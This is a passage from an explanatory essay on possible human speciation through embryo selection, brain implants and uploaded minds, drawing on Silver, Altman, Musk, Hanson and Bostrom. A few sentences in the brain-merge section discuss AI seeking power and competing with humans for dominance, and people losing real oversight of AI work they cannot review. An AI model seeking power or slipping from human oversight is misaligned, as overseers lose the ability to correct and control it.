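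Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, and larger effects over several generations. They also discussed growing eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could pick the best embryo, turn its stem cells into eggs or sperm, combine them with those from another chosen embryo, and repeat the cycle several times before anyone was born. Several generations of selection might then take a few years. If the technique became safe in humans, Silver's founders could get far ahead without adding synthetic genes.

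### Editing many variants at once

Silver imagined enhancement mainly as adding new genes. He expected scientists to identify all 100,000 human genes within a decade and to work out their functions a decade or two later. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and most traits that interest parents depend on a great many variants with tiny effects. Zimmer objected in 2003 that making a child significantly smarter might mean changing hundreds or thousands of genes without knowing how they interact.

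In *Heritable polygenic editing*, published in Nature in January 2025, the geneticist Peter Visscher and three colleagues modelled the effects of editing several genetic variants at once. They calculated that changing a fairly small number of variants in an embryo could in theory greatly reduce the risk of coronary artery disease, Alzheimer's disease, major depression, diabetes and schizophrenia. They thought such editing might become feasible within three decades and warned that it could widen health inequalities.

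Shai Carmi, a senior author on the 2019 embryo selection study, replied in the same journal with the legal scholar Henry Greely and the geneticist Kevin Mitchell. They called embryo editing against disease unsafe and unproven. Editing a variant would achieve nothing if it is associated with a disease only because it sits near the variant that causes it. Many variants also affect more than one trait, so an edit that lowers one risk may raise another. Nobody has shown that a laboratory can make many edits in a human embryo without damaging it.

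These objections apply even more strongly to intelligence than to disease. Some variants have a large effect on cholesterol or the risk of Alzheimer's, so a few edits could matter, but geneticists know of no common variants with comparable effects on IQ. Visscher's results make it more plausible that a rich minority could one day inherit better health, but they give much less support to Silver's forecast of a dynasty of enhanced scientists.

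### What companies sell and plan

Companies have offered polygenic scores for embryos since about 2019, at first for diseases. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, lists educational attainment, height and skin tone among the traits these tests now cover. It adds that fertility clinics do not offer the tests as standard care, and that professional societies have warned that the tests are not ready for that. According to *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, most of the evidence comes from modelling rather than from children.

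Some companies even screen embryos for predicted IQ. In October 2024 The Guardian reported that an American start-up, Heliospect Genomics, had told prospective customers that selection could raise a child's IQ by more than six points, which is about The Infinitesimal's upper bound for ten embryos. In 2025 two other American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, began to market predictions that included IQ.

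Customers may not use these predictions as Silver assumed. In diyhpl.us' *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview transcript, Jonathan Anomaly, who works for Herasight, explains that most parents do not simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, but also weigh disease risks and other traits. Such selection would still favour the children of people who could afford it, but different families would select for different traits.

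Heritable editing is much further from sale. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced in 2025 that they would research embryo editing. Both said they aimed to prevent inherited disease, which would not count as enhancement.

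### Yesterday's enhancements

Silver's GenRich keep adding genes in each generation, but he treats them as one class. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Yesterday's Child* (2019) that steady progress would soon leave each enhanced child out of date. Gene editing is nowhere near good enough to enhance people, he argued, so anyone who thinks the subject worth debating must assume that it will improve quickly. If it does, each year's enhancements will be better than the last, and children enhanced earlier will be unable to exchange the genomes chosen for them before birth for newer ones.

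On this argument, no single line would separate the enhanced from everyone else. A person with the edits of 2080 might be as far behind a person with those of 2110 as they were ahead of a Natural. Employers who preferred the newest enhancements would pass over older GenRich as well as Naturals. Enhancements would also vary between countries if people edit themselves differently where regulations and incentives differ, as Enriquez expects in *True Human Diversity is Finally Imaginable. Are We Ready?*

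How much this matters depends on how quickly enhancement improves, and embryo selection looks too weak to produce Sparrow's effect. If scores improved from explaining 4.9 per cent of the variance to explaining 14 per cent, the upper bound, later children would have an advantage of about two and a half IQ points over earlier ones, too little to notice in an individual. Better scores of the same kind could add nothing beyond that bound. Sparrow's argument depends on powerful editing that keeps improving for decades.

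Layers that differ by date of birth would also be unlikely to become separate lineages. Each cohort would include the parents of a later one, and people born a few years apart often marry. To last, a layer would have to depend on something families pass on, such as wealth, religion or nationality, and its members would have to refuse to marry into more groups as the number of layers grew.

### A human generation and a generation of models

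Any method of producing Silver's enhanced class would be limited by the time children take to grow up. A child from an embryo chosen in October 2026 would be born in the summer of 2027 and turn twenty in 2047. Stem-cell techniques might fit several rounds of selection into the years before a birth, but they would not shorten childhood. Researchers would also need decades to learn whether an enhancement worked as intended and what harm it did.

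AI developers work on a much shorter cycle. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The leading companies have replaced their best models several times since then, while a child implanted as an embryo that month would now be three years old. IBM announced its first Granite models in 2023, and by 2025 Laufer and colleagues could trace one Granite family through five generations of descendants, which would take humans about 125 years.

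A generation of AI models is not equivalent to a human generation. A fine-tuned model may be no better than its parent, so the number of descendants doesn't show how capable AI will be in 2047. But developers can test a new model within weeks and correct a mistake in the next version or withdraw the model, whereas a mistake in an embryo's genome would stay with the person for life and might pass to their children.

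## The plan to merge human brains with AI

Editing embryos offers nothing to people already alive, but a link between brain and computer could in principle raise an adult's abilities immediately, and its maker could improve the software every few weeks. Sam Altman and Elon Musk have both proposed such links as a way for people to keep up with machines. Altman runs OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016.

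### Altman's argument from conflict

Altman, in *The Merge*, a blog post from 2017, argued roughly as follows:

1. Unless people destroy themselves first, they will build AI more intelligent than they are.
2. Humans and such an AI will both want to be the dominant species, and only one can be.
3. Two species that want the same thing will come into conflict if only one can have it.
4. Humans who do not merge will serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then become a side branch of the evolutionary tree. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system.)
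5. If people and machines merge, they can form one team whose members care about everyone's well-being.

He concluded that a merge is "probably our best-case scenario".

Altman defends the first premise by saying that science eventually achieves whatever physics allows. He gives no reason for the second, though the argument depends on it. AI safety researchers have argued for it on the grounds that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI might seek power without valuing it for its own sake. But an AI that sought power for that reason would have little use for a slower human partner. The fifth premise is also doubtful. Humans belong to one species and still fight wars, and giving a person a machine's abilities does not make the machine care about people.

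Altman also uses "merge" to mean very different things. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones and social media feeds steer people while people improve the algorithms. He thought it might involve electrodes in the brain, or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that such a friendship is not a true merge, because it would leave two parties who could still come into conflict, which is the problem Altman wanted merging to solve.

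Musk's case depends more on speed. He has said in interviews that even a benevolent superhuman AI would leave people like house cats, and that a fast enough connection to it would let people go along for the ride. He thinks phones already extend the mind, but people can only send information to them slowly, with their thumbs. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* reports that he hopes implant users will eventually transmit information faster than by speaking or typing.

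On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted "to build tools to augment and elevate people", not "entities to replace them". In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026), who also wrote the Nautilus essay on war between space colonies, contrasts this with the 2017 post. The two statements are hard to reconcile. People have no need to merge with AI for protection if it remains a tool, because a tool does not compete with them for dominance, and calling AI a tool is misleading if it is a rival species. Altman may have changed his mind, or he may think that OpenAI can choose which kind of AI it builds.

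### What Neuralink's patients can do

Neuralink's implant sits in the skull. A surgical robot inserts threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement, and software turns the activity of nearby neurons into commands. Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident, became the first recipient in January 2024. In *The Merge*, a profile for LIFE magazine, Vance describes AI as "fused right into his brain", which overstates the connection. The implant reads signals from a small patch of cortex and sends nothing back, so Arbaugh has to look at the screen to see what the computer has done.

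In 2024 Musk forecast that Neuralink would have a thousand patients by 2026. It had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by 25 November. That day the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a more advanced trial, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The trial will enrol people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) points out that the implant remains experimental and that even a successful trial would not guarantee approval.

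Participants use the implant to move a cursor, play games, write code and draw. One fed himself with a robotic arm. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of their ten fingers, with each movement matched to a letter. A separate trial aims to restore speech. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports an early result from one participant, who reached 75 words a minute with a 5.8 per cent error rate.

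Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second. Researchers commonly calculate the rate as

B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − I) / t,

where N is the number of possible targets, C and I are the numbers of correct and incorrect selections, and t is the time in seconds. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct selection counts for about 9.8 bits. In October 2026 the company reported a record of 11.32 bits per second, which on such a grid would take about 69 correct selections a minute and no mistakes. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts able-bodied mouse users at 8 to 10. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that laboratories use different tasks and formulas, and that the record comes from the company's own publication.

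All of this restores abilities that illness or injury took away. An implant that lets a paralysed woman beat most mouse users is still a treatment, because its purpose is to let her use a computer again. A healthy person would gain much less. They might select targets slightly faster, but they can already talk at about 150 words a minute, twice the speed of Neuralink's speech implant, without brain surgery. Contrary Research reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved consistently safe.

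### Rival devices and Merge Labs

University researchers have produced some of the best evidence that brain implants can restore lost abilities. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, describes a man with ALS who used a speech implant at home for two years and worked full time. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that a person with a spinal cord injury used another academic device to type 22 words a minute, with 1.6 per cent of the words wrong.

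Companies differ mainly in how close they place electrodes to the neurons. Synchron puts them in a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but gives a weaker signal. Paradromics, like Neuralink, puts them in the cortex. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Paradromics researchers, estimates about 1 bit per second for devices in blood vessels and 10 for electrodes on the brain's surface. It reports more than 200 for the company's own device, but in animals. The researchers played sounds to the animals and used activity in the hearing area of the brain to work out which sounds had been played. The result measures how well the device reads a brain and doesn't show how quickly a person can decide what to say.

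Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which announced itself on 15 January 2026 with $252 million from investors. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) confirms that OpenAI invested and says Altman is a co-founder "in a personal capacity". The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* notes that the size of OpenAI's share is unknown. Merge Labs says its long-term mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence, and Musk has likewise described a "symbiosis" with AI as Neuralink's ultimate purpose.

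The company plans to connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes and to send and receive information by ultrasound, without implants in brain tissue. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, focused ultrasound can change how often neurons fire, and genetic engineering could make chosen cells more sensitive to it. The sensors might sit just below the skull, so the method could still require surgery. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) quotes the company as thinking "in decades rather than years". UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* reports that Altman has said he would not have anything implanted in his head.

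Other companies are working on ultrasound. Constantin's *'The pieces are finally in place'* (2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October 2026 for a device that needs no surgery. In *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), the company Aleph estimates that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain, whereas ultrasound can map blood flow throughout it. Blood flow rises where neurons are active, but only after a second or more, which would make fast communication difficult.

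### The bottleneck

The table measures both text and cursor movements in bits so that they can be compared. For text, it counts five characters to a word and uses the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that a letter of English carries about one bit of information, because a reader can guess so much from the context. The figures don't account for errors, and the cursor scores assume that all targets are equally likely, so small differences mean little.

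| Channel | Speed | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Academic typing implant | 22 words a minute | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, imagined fingers | 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Neuralink, speech | 75 words a minute | 6 |
| Able-bodied mouse user | | 8 to 10 |
| Neuralink, cursor record | | 11.3 |
| Ordinary conversation | 150 words a minute | 12.5 |
| AI model writing 100 tokens (word fragments) a second | 4,500 words a minute | 375 |
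| Fast link between two data-centre servers | 400 gigabits a second | 400 billion |

The best human implant result is therefore no faster than talking. One AI model can write to another at thirty times the speed of conversation, and a server link has about 35 billion times the capacity of Neuralink's record. The last comparison overstates the machines' advantage because it sets raw capacity against useful information. Neuralink says its electrodes pick up roughly 200 million bits of raw signal a second, from which its software extracts about eleven bits of intended movement.

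A better connection may not raise that number much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people act on about 10 bits per second whether they are typing, speaking or playing a video game. If thought runs at that pace too, more electrodes would only read the same decisions more accurately. Defenders of implants can answer that speech and movement leave out much of what a person has in mind, such as a detailed mental image. Aleph's point that electrodes reach little of the brain supports them, but nobody has shown that a person can deliberately send such images quickly.

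Nick Bostrom doubted the value of faster input as well. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he observed that the eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and that a large part of the cortex specialises in interpreting them. He argued that more data would not help people think faster unless the rest of the brain improved too, and that a device able to do that work would already be an artificial general intelligence. He also thought that computers outside the body could provide most of an implant's benefits, while being safer and easier to upgrade. A paralysed patient may accept the risks of infection, bleeding and displaced electrodes, but a healthy person probably should not. Some of Arbaugh's threads moved out of place within weeks, and Neuralink had to rewrite its software to restore his control.

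A simple calculation shows what happens as the machine improves. Suppose a job takes an hour, half of it done by a person and half by the AI connected to their brain. If the AI becomes k times faster, the job takes

T = 30 + 30/k minutes.

With an AI ten times faster, the job takes 33 minutes, and with one a thousand times faster it still takes just over 30. If an AI working alone could originally have done the whole job in an hour, the same thousandfold improvement would cut its time to 3.6 seconds, about one five-hundredth of the time the merged pair would take. Anyone competing with such a system would have a strong reason to give the person less to do.

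### Leaving people with the goals

Supporters of merging can reply that the human part should shrink. The brain need not do half the work if it supplies the goals and approves the results. This takes very little bandwidth. Choosing one plan out of a thousand conveys only ten bits, which takes about a second at the present record speed.

Neuralink has already tested a prototype of something similar in the home of a patient with ALS. He silently addressed the implant and stated a task, and Grok, the AI developed by Musk's company xAI, took control of the computer and carried it out. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that the company tried this with only one participant and has published no detailed figures on its reliability.

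Deciding whether to approve an AI's work takes much longer than sending the approval. A person reads about 250 words a minute, so reading everything an AI wrote in an hour, at the speed in the table, would take 18 hours. Another AI could summarise the work, but the person would then be approving the summary. A person without enough time to understand the work could go on approving it for years without having any control over it.

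The reply also weakens the case for implants. A healthy person can state a goal or reject a plan aloud, so someone with a microphone and the same AI could do the job almost as well as someone with an implant. An implant would help with oversight only if it let people understand more, and no existing device does that. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* suggests that people will need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their collective grasp on the world. That would take something closer to the upgraded brain that Bostrom described than to anything Neuralink has tested.

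### Who would survive, and who would be in charge

A deeper merger would replace more of the brain. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *Artificial You* (2019), doubts that the person would survive it. Many advocates of enhancement think of a person as a pattern of information, which could continue on chips as a program continues on a new computer. Schneider replies that radical enhancement changes the pattern. Someone who gained new senses, gave up old habits of thought and multiplied their memory might have a very different pattern, and advocates have no principled way to say how much change is too much. She adds that nobody knows whether chips can support consciousness.

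Ordinary life also changes people greatly between the ages of ten and sixty. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is the right psychological connections between the earlier and later person, not strict identity. On his view, a slow merger might be acceptable if memories and intentions carried over. Schneider's objection hardly applies to today's implants, which replace no brain tissue, although some patients with other brain devices have reported changes in personality. The objection does count against Altman's argument that humans should merge to avoid being replaced, because merging would itself replace them if they did not survive it.

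Control of the link is a more immediate problem. OpenAI expects interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals, so the software must sometimes guess. Neuralink has shown a cursor that jumps to the target the software predicts the user wants. The user can see when the cursor goes to the wrong place, but if a future device also sent signals into the brain, its user might mistake a suggestion for their own idea. The company that wrote the software would have a commercial interest in what it suggested.

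Users would also depend on the company's survival. The American firm Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, leaving more than 350 people with obsolete devices in their eyes. Courts have begun to protect brain data. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete recordings of a former senator's brain activity. But a right to have data deleted would not let users decide how software interprets their signals or keep an implant working after its maker closes.

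### Whether merging would prevent a split

Connecting a brain to a computer would not merge the human and machine lines of descent, because children do not inherit implants. Some biologists think that people and AI could develop joint inheritance without implants.

AI systems without a human partner would also still exist after a merge. They would not have the human bottleneck, so the rival species Altman described would remain and would probably be faster than the merged humans. Governments could ban these systems, and Altman did call for worldwide coordination. But an agreement strong enough to stop anyone from running independent AI would prevent most of the conflict he feared, even if nobody merged. Merged people might not form one team either, since some would use Musk's AI and others Altman's.

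The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* observes that writers usually present the merge as inevitable and universal. Torres instead expects that rich people will merge and everyone else will be left behind, and concludes that "by Altman's own account" the rest face enslavement and elimination. Altman did not predict this in his post. He hoped for one team that cared about everyone, but he did not explain how people who could not afford to merge, or did not want to, would join it.

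The gap between connected and unconnected people would depend on how much the connection itself added. If implants remained no faster than speech, an unconnected person with the same AI would lose very little, and unequal access to AI would matter more than unequal access to implants. If a later device greatly improved understanding or memory, connected people might soon prefer to work with and marry each other, although each of their children would still need an operation to be connected.

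## Uploaded minds competing with one another

With an implant, the biological brain remains part of the system and limits its speed. Brain emulation would remove that limit by running the whole mind as software, which its owner could speed up and copy. Writers often call emulating a particular person "uploading". Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson have both asked what would happen if many such copies had to compete for work and computing power. Hanson expected the copies to remain recognisably human, while Bostrom feared that competition might eventually remove everything that made their lives worth having.

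### From a preserved brain to a running program

To emulate a person, technicians would preserve the brain, scan it, build a model from the scans and run the model on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the result from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the original. An emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. A chatbot trained on somebody's diary is a simulation, and if a friend asked it about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

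Preservation may be the easiest step in uploading a mind. Future Timeline (2026) describes a preprint in which researchers preserved whole pig brains. When they worked within a limited window, they could still see clear synapses (the junctions between neurons) and trace the neurons' branches under an electron microscope. They did not recover any activity or memory. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* shows an earlier pig brain, entered for a prize that required the wiring of a whole large brain to survive.

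Scanning destroys the brain, because it has to be cut into slices only tens of nanometres thick. Software then traces the neurons, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of every neuron and its connections. Most of the figures in the table come from Zanichelli and colleagues. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the male fly's map this September. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes the draft zebrafish map, which still needs about 35 person-years of proofreading.

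| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | about ten complete nervous systems | about half |
| Adult fruit fly | 139,255 (female brain); 166,000 (male brain and nerve cord) | complete | tens of thousands |
| Larval zebrafish | about 140,000 in the draft map | whole brain, not fully checked | about 80 per cent of the brain |
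| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain | about 1 million |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, about 0.00007 per cent of the brain | tiny areas, in patients |

In the human sample, proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of some 16,000 cells. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, but at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. The images of that brain would fill more than two billion one-terabyte drives.

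### What the models leave out

A connectome shows which neurons connect and at how many points, but not how strong each connection is or how learning changes it. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley turned the female fly's connectome into a working model. According to the Russian article *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026), they took only the pattern of connections and the number of contacts from the map. Machine learning had predicted each neuron's chemical signal from images, and the researchers gave every neuron the same electrical threshold because nobody can measure every neuron's threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-tasting neurons, activity spread to the neuron that extends the proboscis, as it does in a living fly. Experiments on real flies confirmed some of the model's predictions and contradicted others.

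In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems gave this model a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The animated fly walked, groomed itself and ate. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the model could have controlled the body when it seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, wrote that he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Hanson, another Eon adviser, reposted the criticism.

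Computers can already run much larger models. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. In his essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, the physician Max Schons, who led the 2025 report with Zanichelli, writes that the Fudan team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron about 600 connections, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The project showed that a supercomputer can simulate that many simple neurons, but nobody yet knows how to connect them correctly.

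The main obstacle to uploading minds is a lack of data. No team has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals. Researchers would have to learn from small animals how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, then hope the same rules held in people. Brain models also mostly omit the hormones and other chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.

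Schons optimistically estimates that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He adds that it could easily cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains, so an emulation might think like a human without being a copy of anyone. Copying a particular person would be harder still. According to a review reported in The Brighter Side News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, the limits of measurement are a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power.

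### Hanson's economy of copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson works out the economics of a world in which emulations, which he calls "ems", are cheap. Suppose running an em costs $1 an hour and an em accountant earns $30. Anyone with a spare computer can make $29 an hour by running another copy of the accountant. As more people do this, the accountants' pay falls until it barely covers the $1 running cost. Human wages have stayed well above subsistence partly because a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, whereas a copied em could start work immediately.

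Employers would want copies of the most productive workers, so Hanson expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand people. Many copies would work for only a few hours, on one task, and then end or retire. A typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a human, and the economy might double every month or so. Ordinary people could no longer earn a living by working, but they would begin the period owning most of the world's capital and could live on the returns. Hanson warns that people without property, insurance or charity might starve.

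The argument about wages is sound if copies are cheap and nobody restricts copying, but neither is certain. Schons estimates that a human-scale model would need about 20,000 GPUs even with the simplest possible neurons. If each GPU cost $2 an hour to rent, running one uploaded mind would cost $40,000 an hour, and no employer would use it to replace an accountant. If computing costs halved every two and a half years, it would take about 27 years for the cost to fall to $20 an hour. Governments could also limit the number of copies, which would keep wages up for as long as they could enforce the limit.

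Hanson also assumes that emulation arrives before other kinds of AI can do most human jobs. That now looks unlikely, because AI is improving quickly and Schons thinks human emulation is far away. Ems might then arrive in an economy that already has cheaper AI workers, and few employers would want to hire an em.

### A human branch or a machine branch

At first, ems of particular people would have a strong claim to be a branch of humanity, because they would keep their originals' memories and affections. But like other software, they would reproduce by being copied and would depend on machines to run. They would need no more recruits after the first successful scans, whereas Bernal's mechanised minority had to keep recruiting from people born in the ordinary way.

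Ems would also descend from very few people. If a thousand people out of eight billion supplied nearly all the ems, only one person in eight million would have descendants among them. A generic emulation, built from many people's data, would have no single human original. Ems might still speak human languages and miss human food, but most families would have no closer connection to them than to any other machines. Ems are best described as a human branch at first, but they would become harder to distinguish from a machine branch as owners edited them or combined parts of different minds.

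Values could drift across a population of ems even if many individual ems kept theirs. Suppose one of Hanson's originals loves playing the piano. Her copies take different jobs, and after a few months some have lost interest in music and work an extra hour every evening. Employers order more copies of those ems. The others still love the piano, but their share of the population shrinks each month, until hardly any of the original's descendants play.

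### Bostrom's two bad endings

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that we can't rely on evolution to lead somewhere good just because it has produced ever more complex and intelligent creatures so far. He points out that only planets where evolution went well have anyone to look back on it, so humanity's history is poor evidence of where evolution tends to lead. He describes two futures in which complexity and intelligence keep increasing while everything people value disappears.

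In the first scenario, uploaded minds begin to outsource their mental abilities. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, hires a language module to express its thoughts, and lets an executive module manage its life. Modules that fit a common standard work together better, so they spread. Uploads that still do everything themselves lose business to the rest. Eventually there may be no whole minds left, only networks of modules that produce enormous wealth but are not conscious, which Bostrom calls "an uninhabited society".

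In the second, the workers remain conscious but have nothing to enjoy. People make jokes, dance, fall in love and play games for their own sake. Bostrom thinks these tastes helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help an upload. The most successful workers might be those that do dull, repetitive work without stopping, to make tiny improvements in some measure of output.

Bostrom calls minds that keep consciousness and such interests "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. Their rivals are "fitness-maximizers", which put everything into surviving and multiplying. People today are not fitness-maximizers, since hardly any man donates as much sperm as he can, though that would probably give him the most children. Bostrom thinks people can live this way because human evolution is slow and has not yet adapted them to modern conditions. Uploads could double their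 numbers in days, so evolution would adapt them to their conditions much sooner.

### How a small advantage takes over

Suppose a population contains equal numbers of two variants, and one of them leaves 1 per cent more copies in each copying cycle. After n cycles the odds in its favour are

1.01^n to 1.

| Copying cycles | Odds | Time, at one cycle a day | Time, at 25 years a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
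| 100 | 2.7 to 1 | about 3 months | 2,500 years |
| 500 | 145 to 1 | about 1.4 years | 12,500 years |
| 1,000 | about 20,000 to 1 | about 2.7 years | 25,000 years |

Even a variant that began as one mind in a million would outnumber its rivals after about 1,400 cycles. But its advantage has to be heritable and last for the whole period. If pianists turned out to be better at some new kind of work after 300 cycles, the trend would reverse.

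By the same calculation, even a weak remedy could be enough. A rule that removed about 1 per cent of the faster variant's copies in every cycle would keep the odds constant. Bostrom suggests something similar, a tax on outsourcing and a subsidy for eudaemonic minds. Society would still benefit from outsourcing where it was most useful, and from unconscious robots that created wealth for everyone else.

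Bostrom thought it would be much harder to prevent fitness-maximizers from appearing in the first place. Software can rule out random mutations by checking that each copy is identical to the original, but it cannot predict what a mind will become after years of learning or after someone adds a new module. Bostrom suggests that an upload might appoint an unaltered copy of itself to reverse any change it would not have approved of beforehand. That could protect an individual's values, but it would not affect uploads who made no such arrangement. Some people alive today would probably be glad to give up leisure and copy themselves as often as possible, so the population would contain fitness-maximizers from the beginning.

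### Whether consciousness and play might be useful

Bostrom does not claim that either future is likely. Both depend on the assumption that consciousness or enjoyment makes a mind less competitive, and nobody knows whether that is true. If any mind that can plan, learn and monitor itself is conscious, a mind that lost consciousness would lose those abilities too. Play may help minds discover things that routine work would miss. Bostrom also accepts that abilities might work best in roughly human-sized bundles, because a mathematics module may have to fit closely with a language module. Hanson assumes ems would be hard to take apart or redesign, which is partly why his ems keep human friendships and feelings.

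Play could also be a way to show off. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to grow one, and human art and humour may have begun in a similar way. Bostrom doubts that this use would preserve art and humour among uploads. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. An auditor could certify an upload's abilities by inspecting its code, with fewer resources than it would take to demonstrate them through a poem. Some displays also have no value in themselves, such as ceremonies in which rival chiefs destroyed their own property.

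These are good answers about display, but they don't address the more basic uncertainty about consciousness. The second future also seems less likely than the first. If owners could alter minds freely, they could make workers enjoy their work, and contented workers might do it at least as well as unhappy ones. Bostrom might reply that a mind which enjoyed only improving the eighth decimal place of some economic measure would still have lost most of what gives human life its value.

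### Whether wealth could protect slower minds

Slower-growing minds might survive by owning assets. In Hanson's scenario, retired humans do not have to outwork the ems because they own part of the economy that the ems are expanding. Suppose the economy doubled every month for two years, and human investors earned the same rate of return as everyone else but spent a tenth of their returns while the others reinvested everything. The humans' wealth would still grow about three-million-fold, but their share of the total would fall to about a fifth of its starting level.

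Bostrom says eudaemonic minds could lose either by running out of resources and dying out, or by surviving, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as a shrinking fraction of the population. He regards the second as a disaster too, because the fitness-maximizers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. This objection is much weaker than the objection to extinction, because Hanson's retirees would be far richer than before and might not mind that other people owned distant asteroids.

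The greater difficulty is keeping their property. Bostrom thinks powerful competitors might steal it or persuade governments to change the law in their own favour. If ems thought a thousand times faster than humans, they would experience two thousand years in two calendar years, longer than almost any property claim in human history has lasted. Owners' values might also change, or their heirs might care more about growth than music. Millions of people might want eudaemonic life to continue, but each could leave the others to pay for it.

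### Why Bostrom thought only a singleton would work

A country could tax fitness-maximizers within its borders, but Bostrom argues that a rival without such a tax would then grow faster, so the same competition would resume between countries. The first country might even foresee this and abandon its tax early. Bostrom concludes that if evolution does tend towards one of the two bad endings, only a singleton could prevent it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control major features of its territory, including taxation.

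Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a moral code that its followers uphold by favouring one another. This breadth makes his conclusion less alarming, but also closer to being true by definition, since almost any arrangement strong enough to control evolution everywhere would count as a singleton.

Coordination that falls short of his definition might still be enough. Nearly every country has phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, without a world government forcing them to. A treaty on copying minds could work similarly if breaches were easy to detect and complying required little sacrifice. If a variant had only a 1 per cent advantage, inspectors could wait until it became noticeable, because it would take more than 900 cycles to grow from one mind in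 a million to one in a hundred. With a 50 per cent advantage, it would take only 23 cycles. Inspectors would also have to read and understand other people's software, which is much harder than finding a chemical factory.

Bostrom's argument about rival powers is strongest where resources have no owner. A slow-growing country with secure borders can keep what it has, however fast its neighbours grow. But in space, whoever arrives first may take everything, so powers that don't coordinate would have good reason to race. That is a reason to agree on ownership before anyone leaves, and such an agreement might not require a singleton.

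### The dangers of a singleton

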